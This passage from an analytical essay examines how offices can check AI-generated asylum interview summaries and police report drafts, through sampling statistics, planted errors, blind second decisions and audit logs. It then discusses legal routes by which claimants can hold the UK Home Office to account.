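He is also unlikely to recognise the five cases when he meets them, because in most of them nothing will seem wrong to him. If he had noticed that the summary was misleading, he would presumably have corrected for it, and it wouldn't have changed the decision. He might learn of one later if the claimant appeals and someone tells him the result.

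This limits what an office can learn from an error inbox such as the one for APS, which counts only the mistakes that users notice and report. In a hypothetical office with 100 officials and 25,000 cases a year, users report half the mistakes they notice, and every mistake they miss changes a decision. In the second year the tool is no better, but users have come to trust it.

| Constructed office | Serious AI mistakes | Noticed and corrected | Reported to the inbox | Missed |
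|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Second year | 1,500 | 600 | 300 | 900 |

The number of people who get the wrong decision because of the tool rises from 500 to 900, while reports fall by 40%. A manager who sees only the reports would probably think the tool had improved.

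## How can an organisation tell whether its checks work?

An organisation that relies on its users' reports learns only about the mistakes they notice. To find the others, it has to look for them itself. The cheapest way is *dip sampling*, checking a small sample of finished work for errors. The Home Office has done this with the interview summaries from ACS.

### Dip sampling the asylum summaries

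Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists in the 2024 pilot had screened every summary and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information. Among the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them, and Context reports that fewer than half said the tool gave them correct information. Either the specialists had missed some faults or the officials distrusted sound summaries, and asking officials how confident they are can't establish which of these happened.

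The Home Office no longer screens every summary now that ACS is in general use. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the department's experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. At an initial assessment, 22% failed, or about 45 summaries. The experts examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 of those failed.

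It is unclear whether only serious errors, such as an invented arrest, count as failures, or also minor ones, such as a misspelt village. It is also unclear how the two stages relate. Open Rights Group counts the 30 failures as 15% of the sample, which implies that the 56 summaries came from the original 203. If the second stage was a recheck that cleared some of the earlier failures, the overall failure rate could be as low as 15%. If all 30 had passed the initial assessment, 75 summaries (37%) failed at one stage or the other.

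According to UA.News, the Home Office says it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. Those results will be much more useful if they include what counts as failure.

Less information is available about APS, the search tool for country information. Anna Turley, by then the minister responsible, confirmed in August that the expert testing Norris described in April had stopped. Open Rights Group says there is now no quality check on the text APS generates. The country notes behind APS change, as do the countries themselves, so stopping the testing seems harder to justify than it would be for a tool that never changes.

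### What 203 summaries can show

A sample gives only an estimate of the failure rate. If $\hat{p}$ is the share that failed and $n$ is the number checked, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 45 failures in 203 summaries, the interval is about 16% to 28%. It applies to all the summaries only if the experts chose their sample at random. If they picked long transcripts, or cases that officials had complained about, the true failure rate is probably lower. If they picked whatever was easiest to check, it may be higher.

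The width of the interval around the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on how many summaries the experts checked. Open Rights Group emphasises that they checked only 0.3% of cases, but that share matters less for the estimate than it seems to. If the Home Office had produced 7,000 summaries instead of 70,000 and the experts had checked the same number, the interval would be hardly any narrower.

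The small share matters much more for the people whose cases were not checked. If 22% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, the experts found 45 of about 15,500 faulty summaries. The Home Office aims to check 2% of asylum decisions, a target it lowered from 3.5%, according to ICIBI. Checking 2% of the summaries would mean reading 1,400. That would narrow the margin of error from about 6 percentage points to about 2, but 98% of the summaries would still be unchecked.

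Even if an office had found no faults in a random sample of 203 summaries, it could not have confidently ruled out any fault rate below about 1.5%. If a share $p$ of all summaries are faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample is $(1-p)^{203}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%. In 70,000 cases, that rate would mean about 1,000 people with a faulty summary.

The sample is also too small to compare groups of claimants. If it included ten summaries for people from one country and two failed, the true failure rate for that country could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

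The failure rate rose from 9% in the pilot to 22% in live use. If the pilot specialists reviewed about as many summaries as the 334 cases that officials logged, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The tool may have got worse, but the reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard, or the cases may have been harder. The Home Office could investigate by giving the same reviewers a mixture of pilot and live summaries, with the transcripts, without telling them which were which.

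### From a faulty summary to a wrong decision

A faulty summary doesn't necessarily change the outcome of a case. The official may find the missing fact in the transcript, or the fact may not affect the claim. Officials also made many mistakes before they had ACS, so an office needs a baseline from that time.

In the Home Office's routine checks, reviewers score each sampled decision from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 is satisfactory. A 3 means the decision has at least one significant error, such as a serious omission. A 4 or 5 means it has at least one "fail" error, which is serious enough that the outcome may not be reliable. The reviewer gives a 4 if the outcome is probably still correct and a 5 if it is probably wrong. ICIBI's figures below group scores of 3 and 4 together.

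| Period | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct | Unsatisfactory and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

(A fail error on safeguarding, security or modern slavery also earns a 5, whatever the outcome, so the last column may slightly overstate the number of wrong decisions.)

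*An analysis of the asylum system* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports a 42% rate of significant or fail errors. If reviewers found the same rate this autumn, they couldn't tell from it whether ACS had done harm, because decisions were improving before ACS was introduced and might have continued to improve without it. The baseline is also uncertain, because ICIBI and the department calculated different satisfactory shares for the same period.

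Changing the labels could make the comparison worse. ICIBI reports that officials had sent ministers a plan to describe decisions scored 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors". Adding those to the satisfactory decisions would bring the "correct" total to 94% in the latest period, without any change in the decisions.

Appeals provide a check from outside the department. In 2025, judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 asylum appeals they decided, according to ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*. This is far above the 6% of decisions that internal reviewers considered wrong. Much of the gap may arise because only some refused claimants appeal and judges may hear new evidence. But internal reviewers may also share the assumptions of the officials whose work they check.

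An office can connect faulty summaries with wrong decisions only if it checks both in the same case. For example, reviewers could take 1,000 random cases, compare each summary with its transcript, and then look for important facts that the decision overlooks.

| Summary (constructed figures) | Cases | Decisions that overlook an important fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 780 | 117 (15%) |
| Faulty | 220 | 66 (30%) |

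If the decisions with faulty summaries had been as good as the others, only 33 of them would have overlooked an important fact. The summaries might explain the other 33. But a long and confusing transcript can mislead both the software and the official, so the reviewers should also check whether the decision overlooks the same fact as the summary. If a summary omits the husband's cousins and the refusal letter discusses them, the official must have learned about them elsewhere, most likely from the transcript. This is a better test of whether officials read the evidence than the Home Office's existing question, which Norris describes as whether the official considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

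### Planting errors on purpose

An office can also test its users directly with *planted errors*, mistakes put into an output on purpose to see whether the user notices. Draft One, the police report tool, has an optional setting for this. The examples in Axon's guide are absurd, such as an international spy network made up of highly trained squirrels and a criminal hiding inside a painting.

The errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into his report, not in the preview, and he can't submit the report or copy the full draft until he has removed them. This makes it harder to submit a report without looking at it. But an officer can find a sentence about a squirrel by skimming, and can tell that it is wrong without checking the recording. Removing it shows only that he read that sentence, so the organisation still doesn't know whether he compared the draft with what happened.

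Some users of Draft One can't make that comparison. When a department creates a new user role, the software by default prevents people in that role from viewing video or hearing audio, though they can still read transcripts and use Draft One. If the transcript contains a misheard word, they can correct it only from memory.

The setting is also more useful as a barrier than as a measure of how well officers check drafts. Axon's guide describes log entries for draft requests and signatures, but none for a planted error that an officer missed on the first attempt. A department that relied on those entries couldn't calculate how often its officers catch planted errors.

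Airport security uses a more realistic test, in which software adds a fake image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Because the image resembles a real threat, a miss suggests that the screener might miss real threats too. However, screeners know that these tests happen and may search more carefully as a result.

With realistic planted errors, an office can estimate how many real ones its users miss. Suppose it plants 100 errors in summaries and users catch 60. In the same summaries, they also correct 90 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 90 are 60% of the total:

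$$\text{estimated real errors} = \frac{90}{0.60} = 150$$

Users would therefore have missed about 60 real errors. If the planted errors had all been obviously absurd, such as mentions of squirrels, users might have caught 98 of them. The same calculation would then give a total of about 92 real errors, with only two missed, which would overstate how well users catch real errors.

A good planted error in an asylum summary would be plausible and detectable only by checking the transcript. For example, the software could change "eight months" to "eight years", or delete the claimant's reason for staying indoors. Deletions are especially worth testing because omissions are harder to notice than false statements. The mammogram experiment suggests that plausible errors can be much harder to catch than absurd ones.

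Plausible planted errors are also more dangerous, because a claimant could be refused if an official misses one and nobody removes it. An office could avoid this by testing officials on closed cases, but they would then know that nothing depended on their answers. In live cases, the software would have to reveal every planted error before the official could issue a decision, and the official would have to reconsider the claim with the correct summary. Even then, the false summary might have affected how the official read the rest of the file. The same risk makes absurd errors a sensible choice for police reports, which officers may have to defend in court.

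### Requiring a minimum number of edits

Draft One can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. Departments choose whether the software blocks a report that falls short or only warns the officer. Removing planted errors doesn't count towards the minimum, but deleting or moving other words does.

Requiring officers to change at least 10% of a draft is a poor way to test whether they checked it. In a 400-word draft, the minimum is 40 words. An officer could meet it by deleting the paragraph that contains the driver's side of the story, which would make the report worse. Another officer might compare the whole draft with the recording, find a single mistake and change "refused" to "agreed". He would be 39 words short of the minimum, even though he had corrected the most important word in the report.

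The rule also forces officers to make unnecessary changes to drafts that are already accurate and complete, and each change could introduce an error. A warning seems better than a block because it prompts a second look without requiring edits. A supervisor could then compare a few reports with their recordings, including some with hardly any edits.

### Blind second decisions

Reviewers can be influenced by the work they are checking. Under the Home Office's scoring system, reviewers judge whether an outcome is "probably correct", so they have to know the outcome. They may also have read a fluent letter explaining it. In K-2207, a reviewer who first reads the sentence "The claimant lived safely in a second city for eight months" may then interpret page 31 of the transcript much as C14 did.

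A *blind second decision* avoids this because another official decides the same claim from the original evidence without seeing the earlier decision. Noise audits also compare several decisions on one file, but blind second decisions can be part of ordinary casework and can test a particular tool.

Suppose an office selects 200 claims and gives each to two officials. A random draw determines which of them gets the AI summary, and neither sees the other's decision. They agree on 148 claims. The constructed results for the other 52 are as follows:

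| Disagreement | Claims |
|---|---|
| Only the official with the summary refuses | 35 |
| Only the official without the summary refuses | 17 |

Officials disagree without AI too, so the 52 disagreements alone are weak evidence that the summary affected decisions. If it made no difference, the disagreements should split about evenly between the two directions, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The office would therefore have good evidence that summaries make refusals more likely, with a net increase of 18 refusals per 200 claims.

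The 200 additional decisions would take at least 240 hours, like the 200 readings in the noise audit. The office would also have to decide what happens to the 52 claimants whose officials disagreed. It would be hard to justify issuing the refusals without asking a third, experienced official to look at those files. Officials who agree may also have made the same mistake, for instance by relying on an outdated country note.

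The people who check decisions need checking too. At the Home Office, technical specialists review officials' work, and senior caseworkers are supposed to review the specialists' work. ICIBI found that some units were not carrying out the senior caseworker reviews. Where they were done, only 38% of the results for decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, compared with 54% in routine sampling. The specialists may have been too lenient, or the senior caseworkers may have looked at weaker decisions. Having both groups score the same decisions, without seeing each other's scores, would help to show which explanation is right.

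### When people work to the measure

A measure of checking becomes less reliable when people have a reason to raise the score, because they may be able to do so without improving the checking or the summaries. Officers who know that nonsense has been planted in the drafts can search for it, and officers who need more edits to meet a target can rearrange a paragraph. A supplier that knows which 20 facts reviewers look for can adjust its prompt so that every summary includes them, even if that leaves less space for other details of the case.

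Other targets can influence officials more than the measure does. The Home Office wants at least 75% of asylum decisions to get a satisfactory score, but no core unit was meeting this target when ICIBI inspected them. In the inspector's survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised quantity of output, and 2% said quality. Officials who expect more trouble for deciding too few claims than for missing an error will probably spend less time checking summaries.

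An office can make its measures harder to game by choosing cases at random after officials have decided them, varying the planted errors, and having people outside the unit do the scoring. It can also avoid rewarding individuals for their scores, because officials who lose a bonus for every planted error they miss have a reason to warn each other about the ones they find.

Managers can also judge checks by whether they exist rather than by what they find. In July 2025, a Home Office assurance team rated the checks within the asylum units "limited", and later raised the rating to "moderate". According to ICIBI, the assessment did not take into account the units' quality scores, which were below the department's own minimum.

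## Who can use the log to hold someone to account?

The asylum units and the team that rated their checks both work for the Home Office. The team may find faults, but a refused claimant can't question it. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues apply this model to algorithmic systems and treat records as material for the actor's explanation.

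On this definition, the office can use the log of K-2207 to hold C14 to account, because his manager can read it, question him and discipline him. The claimant can't yet use it to hold the office to account, because she would first have to learn that AI was used, obtain the record, understand it and take it to a body with power over the office. A claimant whose case involved the UK's asylum tools would have trouble at every one of these steps.

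### Learning that AI was used

When asked in April 2026 how claimants learn about AI in their cases, Norris said that the Home Office does not give them details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. The legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned quotes an earlier reply, in which the department said it would not inform claimants because the summary is an additional aid and the official must still review the full transcript.

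This reason has some merit, since nobody expects an office to list every program its staff open. But a summary is a new account of what the claimant said, and she knows better than anyone whether it is right. The claimant in K-2207 could have quickly spotted the missing cousins.

In their March 2026 opinion, the barristers argue that claimants have a common law right to know that AI is being used and how, and to see the summaries. They think the department's silence is probably unlawful. They also warn that an official who relies on a summary and neglects the transcript may overlook relevant evidence or base the decision on mistaken facts, either of which can make the decision unlawful. They see no such problem if the official properly considers all the source material, and they want an audit trail of each step to verify this.

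The opinion is an argument by lawyers for a campaigning organisation, not a ruling. According to Newswav, the Home Office replied that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that it would strengthen support for caseworkers. That reply doesn't address the barristers' objection to what claimants aren't told, and the barristers had accepted that officials make the decisions. According to Alsherif and Deen, the department has also confirmed that it didn't follow the principles of the AI Playbook, the government's own guidance. Its explanation referred to the pilots, but the Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool's full rollout.

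EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports Open Rights Group's view that the legal opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants who believe AI played a part in their cases. Few applicants are likely to believe this if nobody tells them, and their lawyers may not know either. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says Sara Alsherif of Open Rights Group told WIRED that few migrant organisations or legal practitioners know about the tools.

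### Obtaining the record

A lawyer who knows about the tools can ask for general documents under freedom of information law. The Home Office refused to release the ACS prompt, citing cyber security and possible abuse of the system. The barristers found this hard to understand. Perhaps the department fears that claimants would shape their interview answers to suit the prompt, but a good lawyer would advise them to mention the facts that matter anyway.

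The department has been slow to publish other documents. In April 2026, Norris said that it had completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots and intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in operation. In October, Open Rights Group reported that the department had disclosed the data protection assessments only in redacted form. Central departments must also describe the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making in a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub, but neither ACS nor APS is in it. Bot Mutiny reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, counts both among 11 high-risk AI systems it has found in use across government but missing from the register.

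The regulator doesn't always side with people who request information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversaw data protection and freedom of information, upheld the Home Office's redactions to the business rules of IPIC, the department's system for prioritising immigration cases, under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls. The regulator is now investigating the department's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use ACS and APS and how it trained them.

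Even a complete answer to these requests wouldn't include the summary in K-2207. To get it, the claimant needs to make a subject access request, which asks an organisation for the personal data it holds about the requester. The summary, in entry 3, is plainly about her. UK law exempts data if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers couldn't foresee how the exemption would apply. If the summary is wrong, she can also ask the office to correct it.

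She would find it harder to obtain the rest of the log. Entry 1, the prompt change, concerns every case and isn't her personal data. Entries 4 to 6 record what C14 did with documents about her. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, but usually not which employees did so. UK courts can take account of EU judgments given since the end of 2020 but don't have to follow them. She also can't obtain a record that the office never kept, as may have happened with notes in Canada's Chinook spreadsheets.

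### Understanding it

If the claimant receives entry 3, she sees a model version, a prompt version and a summary that reads well. She can find the fault only by comparing the summary with page 31 of the transcript, and its likely cause only by comparing entry 3 with entry 1, which she doesn't have. She may also need a translator, and her lawyer may have few paid hours for comparing documents.

An office could make this much easier by sending her the summary in her own language before the official decides. This would take time, and some claimants would dispute points of emphasis that don't matter. But instead of an obscure technical record, she would have a summary she could check against what she said. Claimants would also report errors that officials never notice.

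### Reaching a body with power

Several bodies can question the Home Office, but they differ in what they can do about the answer.

| Forum | Power | Difficulty for a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum tribunal | Overturns a refusal | Decides whether she needs protection, not whether the tool was sound |
| High Court | Can rule a practice unlawful | She needs evidence of the practice |
| Data protection regulator | Can reprimand, fine or order changes | Doesn't decide asylum claims |
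| Borders inspector | Inspects and recommends | Can't compel the department to act |
| Parliament | Questions ministers | Can't easily examine one case |

The tribunal can help her the most, but it may be the least useful for holding anyone accountable for the software. If the judge reads page 31 and believes her, she wins without anyone having to mention the summary, so the office might never learn that it was faulty. The tribunal's role may also shrink. EIN has published a warning from Amnesty UK that the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions.

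ICIBI, the borders inspectorate, could examine the tools across many cases. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported in October 2026 that the inspectorate was considering an investigation. The inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up its topics for the following year, but said it couldn't confirm any topic before publishing its priorities. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, according to Open Rights Group. It has promised to publish updated evaluations of the tools, which it will carry out itself.

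An audit could also settle a dispute about whether the tools save time. EIN reports that Open Rights Group found officials have made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Staffing or the mix of cases may have changed, so the drop doesn't show that ACS slowed anyone down. An auditor could use the logs to compare similar cases.

A separate case at the border suggests what consequences the department might face. In October 2024, the Home Office introduced Helios, a new watch-list system, without a proper way for staff to report wrong records. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes how officers sent 87 correction requests in ten days to a team that could no longer correct the records. Errors led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. After the department set up a temporary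 reporting system, staff used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026, and about 5,000 incorrect records were removed. The regulator issued a reprimand, which is a formal criticism without a fine. This is a light penalty for an error that can get someone detained, but the department did have to explain itself to an outsider who could check its answers.

### When a score counts as the decision

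Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Since the Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023, an organisation cannot always avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would be responsible for the decision, and SCHUFA, the only one able to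 explain the score, would have no duty to do so.

Logs could help to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score. Suppose a bank's log shows that staff refused 985 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, and that in 900 of those refusals they opened no document except the score (these figures are invented). Staff who opened nothing else can hardly have relied on the applicants' incomes. The bank could still be right that it would have refused most of these people anyway because they also had low incomes, since a high agreement rate doesn't establish influence. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice didn't ask what lenders would have done without the score. So a log may be enough to meet the legal test even if it can't measure the score's influence.

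The ruling doesn't define "strongly". It also concerns a probability score, and would have to be extended considerably to cover a summary that makes no recommendation. Even if it did cover such summaries, C14 had the transcript open for 49 minutes, so his office would have a good answer to a challenge.

### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered how good an explanation must be. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex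 formula would not. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

To comply with this, an organisation needs a log that shows which version of the software ran, on what data and with what result. Without that, it can't explain what it actually applied. For a score, it can then change one figure, such as the number of late payments, and run the same version again to see how the score changes. A language model's summary would need many runs, because the output varies by chance.

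The right to this explanation is firmly established only for decisions that count as automated under Article 22. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader, covering significant decisions that a deployer bases on output from most kinds of high-risk system, even if an official makes the decision. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

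But a tool that produces neutral summaries may not count as high-risk, in which case the claimant would have no right under Article 86. She also probably couldn't rely on the article before December 2027, because the high-risk rules have been postponed until then. Johari (2026) argues that the delay doesn't suspend the separate procedural duties that asylum authorities owe under the rule against returning people to persecution. If so, an EU claimant may do better to argue that the office failed to examine her claim properly than to wait for the AI Act.

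In a full answer under Article 86, the office could truthfully tell the claimant that C14 read an AI summary before the transcript and then refused her claim because she could return to the second city. But neither she nor the office would know whether reading the summary first had led C14 to refuse for that reason.

### The UK's test of human involvement

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how large a part profiling played. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected can obtain information about it, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as religion, health or sexual orientation, which asylum interviews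 often contain.

A log is well suited to showing that human involvement was not meaningful. If an official signed fifty refusals in a minute, as Cigna's doctors could have done at an average of 1.2 seconds each, describing his training would do little to show that he was meaningfully involved. A log is far less useful for showing that involvement was meaningful, although a court would probably find that C14's was, because his log shows a transcript open to the last page, a search, an edit and a written reason.

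That could be so even if the summary changed the outcome, because the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, and an official influenced by a summary still does. The claimant in K-2207 would therefore fall outside these protections and have to rely on the ordinary duties to consider the evidence and act fairly, which are the basis of the barristers' case.

### When courts trust the record too much

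So far the difficulty has been getting a log to someone who can use it. The UK Post Office scandal shows that courts can convict innocent people when they accept computer records too readily.

Sub-postmasters, who ran local post office branches, used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they make up the difference and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. Many defendants said the system must be wrong, but couldn't prove it.

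In 2019, the High Court found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Fujitsu had held detailed audit data that might have shown what had gone wrong in a branch, but the Post Office had often failed to obtain it or give it to the defence. In May 2024, Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met set conditions, without requiring each person to appeal.

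A rule of evidence made this easier. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, prosecutors had to prove that it was, but Parliament repealed this requirement as impractical. The presumption is sensible because few trials could go ahead if someone had to prove the reliability of every telephone and email server. But a defendant who needs evidence of a fault usually has to get it from the organisation that runs the system. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the rule between January and April 2025. It wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates from material that a device merely captures, such as a photograph or text message. The call didn't itself change the presumption.

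An AI audit log could mislead a court in the same way. Suppose C14 says he never closed the transcript at 11:44, and that the viewer shut down by itself. Entry 6 in the log is under his name, and chained hashes prove that nobody has changed it since, but not that he closed the transcript. Before it treats the entry as proof, a court should ask for the viewer's known faults, a list of who else could act under his login, and the results of any test of the logging software. The claimant should be able to ask for the same things, since she may be the one relying on the log.

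### The official who clicked approve

A log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for behaviour they had little control over. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the workers protect the technology's reputation.

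One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. An investigator who looked only at what the operators did would have seen people failing to respond to a leak.

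Anyone who searches the K-2207 log for someone to blame will find C14, because six of its ten entries are C14's. The administrator who changed the prompt has one. There are none for the manager who wanted one-page summaries, the person who left out references to the transcript, the person who set C14's targets or the supplier of the model.

He is partly to blame, because he added "safely", which nobody had told him. But a good log can also protect him, by showing that the summary omitted the cousins before he ever saw it and that the prompt had changed two days earlier. It would protect him better if entry 1 also named who requested and who approved the change, and if the office kept the test results they had at the time. An office that logs its officials minute by minute but doesn't log its managers has chosen to make the officials answer for mistakes.

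### What record-keeping does to the people recorded

People behave differently when they know that someone may use a record against them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. They use the term *accountability capture* for the way organisations reshape their work so that it produces the records that accountability requires, along with the side effects. (Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, two of the researchers behind the reviewability framework, took part, so this isn't criticism from opponents of record-keeping.)

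Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and some said that colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit. Sixteen said that their organisation had to record things it would prefer not to.

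The sample came from an online recruitment platform and most respondents had at most five years' experience, so these percentages may not hold for an asylum office. But it is easy to imagine the same mechanism there. If managers flag every transcript that an official closes before the last page, officials will learn to scroll to the end. Every log will then show "Last page displayed: 52", and the entry will be weaker evidence that the official read the transcript. If lawyers start to quote officials' search questions in appeals, officials may ask a colleague or use their own phones instead.

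An office may also start using the log for another purpose, though only 18 of the respondents agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. A log introduced to protect claimants also shows how many minutes C14 spends on each transcript, and a manager with a backlog could use it to press him to read faster. Keeping the log out of routine performance management would reduce both problems, but investigators would still need access after a serious error.

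### Judges who use Copilot

The forum may use AI too. Immigration judges in the UK may use Copilot to prepare cases, and can also have it check a draft decision against summaries of the evidence and submissions for omissions, according to Eastern Eye. This could well catch a point that a tired judge has missed. Judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision, and 104,400 asylum appeals are waiting. But comparing a decision with a summary won't reveal anything the summary omits, so if the judge's software also leaves out page 31, the appeal may repeat the mistake it was supposed to correct.

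A claimant who suspects this has even less access to the record than she had at the Home Office. Under English law, nobody can compel a judge to give evidence about how she reached a decision, and most data protection rights, including the right of access, don't apply to data that a judge processes in her judicial role. Under the judiciary's guidance on AI, updated in 2025, judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, though they are personally responsible for what they issue.

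A judge needs this secrecy so that she can try out an argument and abandon it. If the losing side could read her prompts, it would appeal against her passing thoughts. The logs of a government chatbot are also a risk to her independence, because the Home Office is a party to every asylum appeal and no part of the government should be able to see what she typed. The usual safeguard is that she gives public reasons, which a higher court can test against the evidence.

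That safeguard works for faulty reasoning on the page but less well for a fact that never reached the judge, because a decision that omits the cousins can look complete to anyone who hasn't read the transcript. The judiciary could hold the logs itself, where ministers can't access them, and let a senior judge inspect them when there is specific evidence of a problem, such as a citation to a nonexistent case. The parties could also be told which documents the software had summarised. This would reveal nothing about the judge's thinking, and the claimant's lawyer could then point her to page 31 at the hearing.

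### Reopening the cases that a faulty version touched

A log is at its most useful after someone has found a fault. Suppose a reviewer in the constructed office discovers on 14 August that prompt version 12 often drops the reasons behind a claimant's movements. The office restores version 11 that day and then has to find everyone the fault may have affected. The log lets it do this in a few steps (all figures are invented):

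1. List every summary that the tool produced with version 12. There are 5,000.
2. Keep the cases in which an official opened the summary before deciding, or hasn't yet decided. This leaves 4,600.
3. Replace the summaries in the 700 undecided cases.
4. Take the 2,100 refusals among the 3,900 decided cases, and start with people whom the government could soon remove from the country.
5. Compare each stored summary with its transcript. Where an important fact is missing, give the claim to a new official who hasn't seen the summary or the refusal.

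At 72 minutes per transcript, the comparison would take about 2,520 hours. That is a lot of work, but far less than reviewing every refusal since the tool came into use. The office should pause removals in these cases until it has finished.

For this purpose, the office only has to know who was exposed to the fault, just as a car manufacturer recalls every vehicle with a defective brake without working out which ones would have crashed. The new official then decides the claim on the evidence, so nobody has to reconstruct what C14 was thinking, and it doesn't matter that the log can't show whether the summary changed a decision.

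The same approach works for sources. Entry 7 records which country note the search answer was based on. If a note was outdated, or had never existed, as a judge concluded in the Moroccan woman's case, an office with such entries could list every claim in which an official had received an answer based on it. Without them, each claimant's lawyer has to find the same fault separately.

The list will be incomplete if the log is missing information. For example, officials may have emailed a summary to colleagues. An office that deletes its logs after six months can't use them to trace a fault it finds later. The office also needs to keep the full text of the summaries, because it may not be able to generate them again. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it would retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the model behind ACS, the stored summaries will soon be the only evidence of what officials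 read.

Reopening cases this way also spares claimants four steps that most of them fail to complete. The claimant in K-2207 doesn't have to know that the tool exists, request a record, interpret it or find a body that will consider her complaint. She is on the list because entry 3 contains her case number and the number 12.
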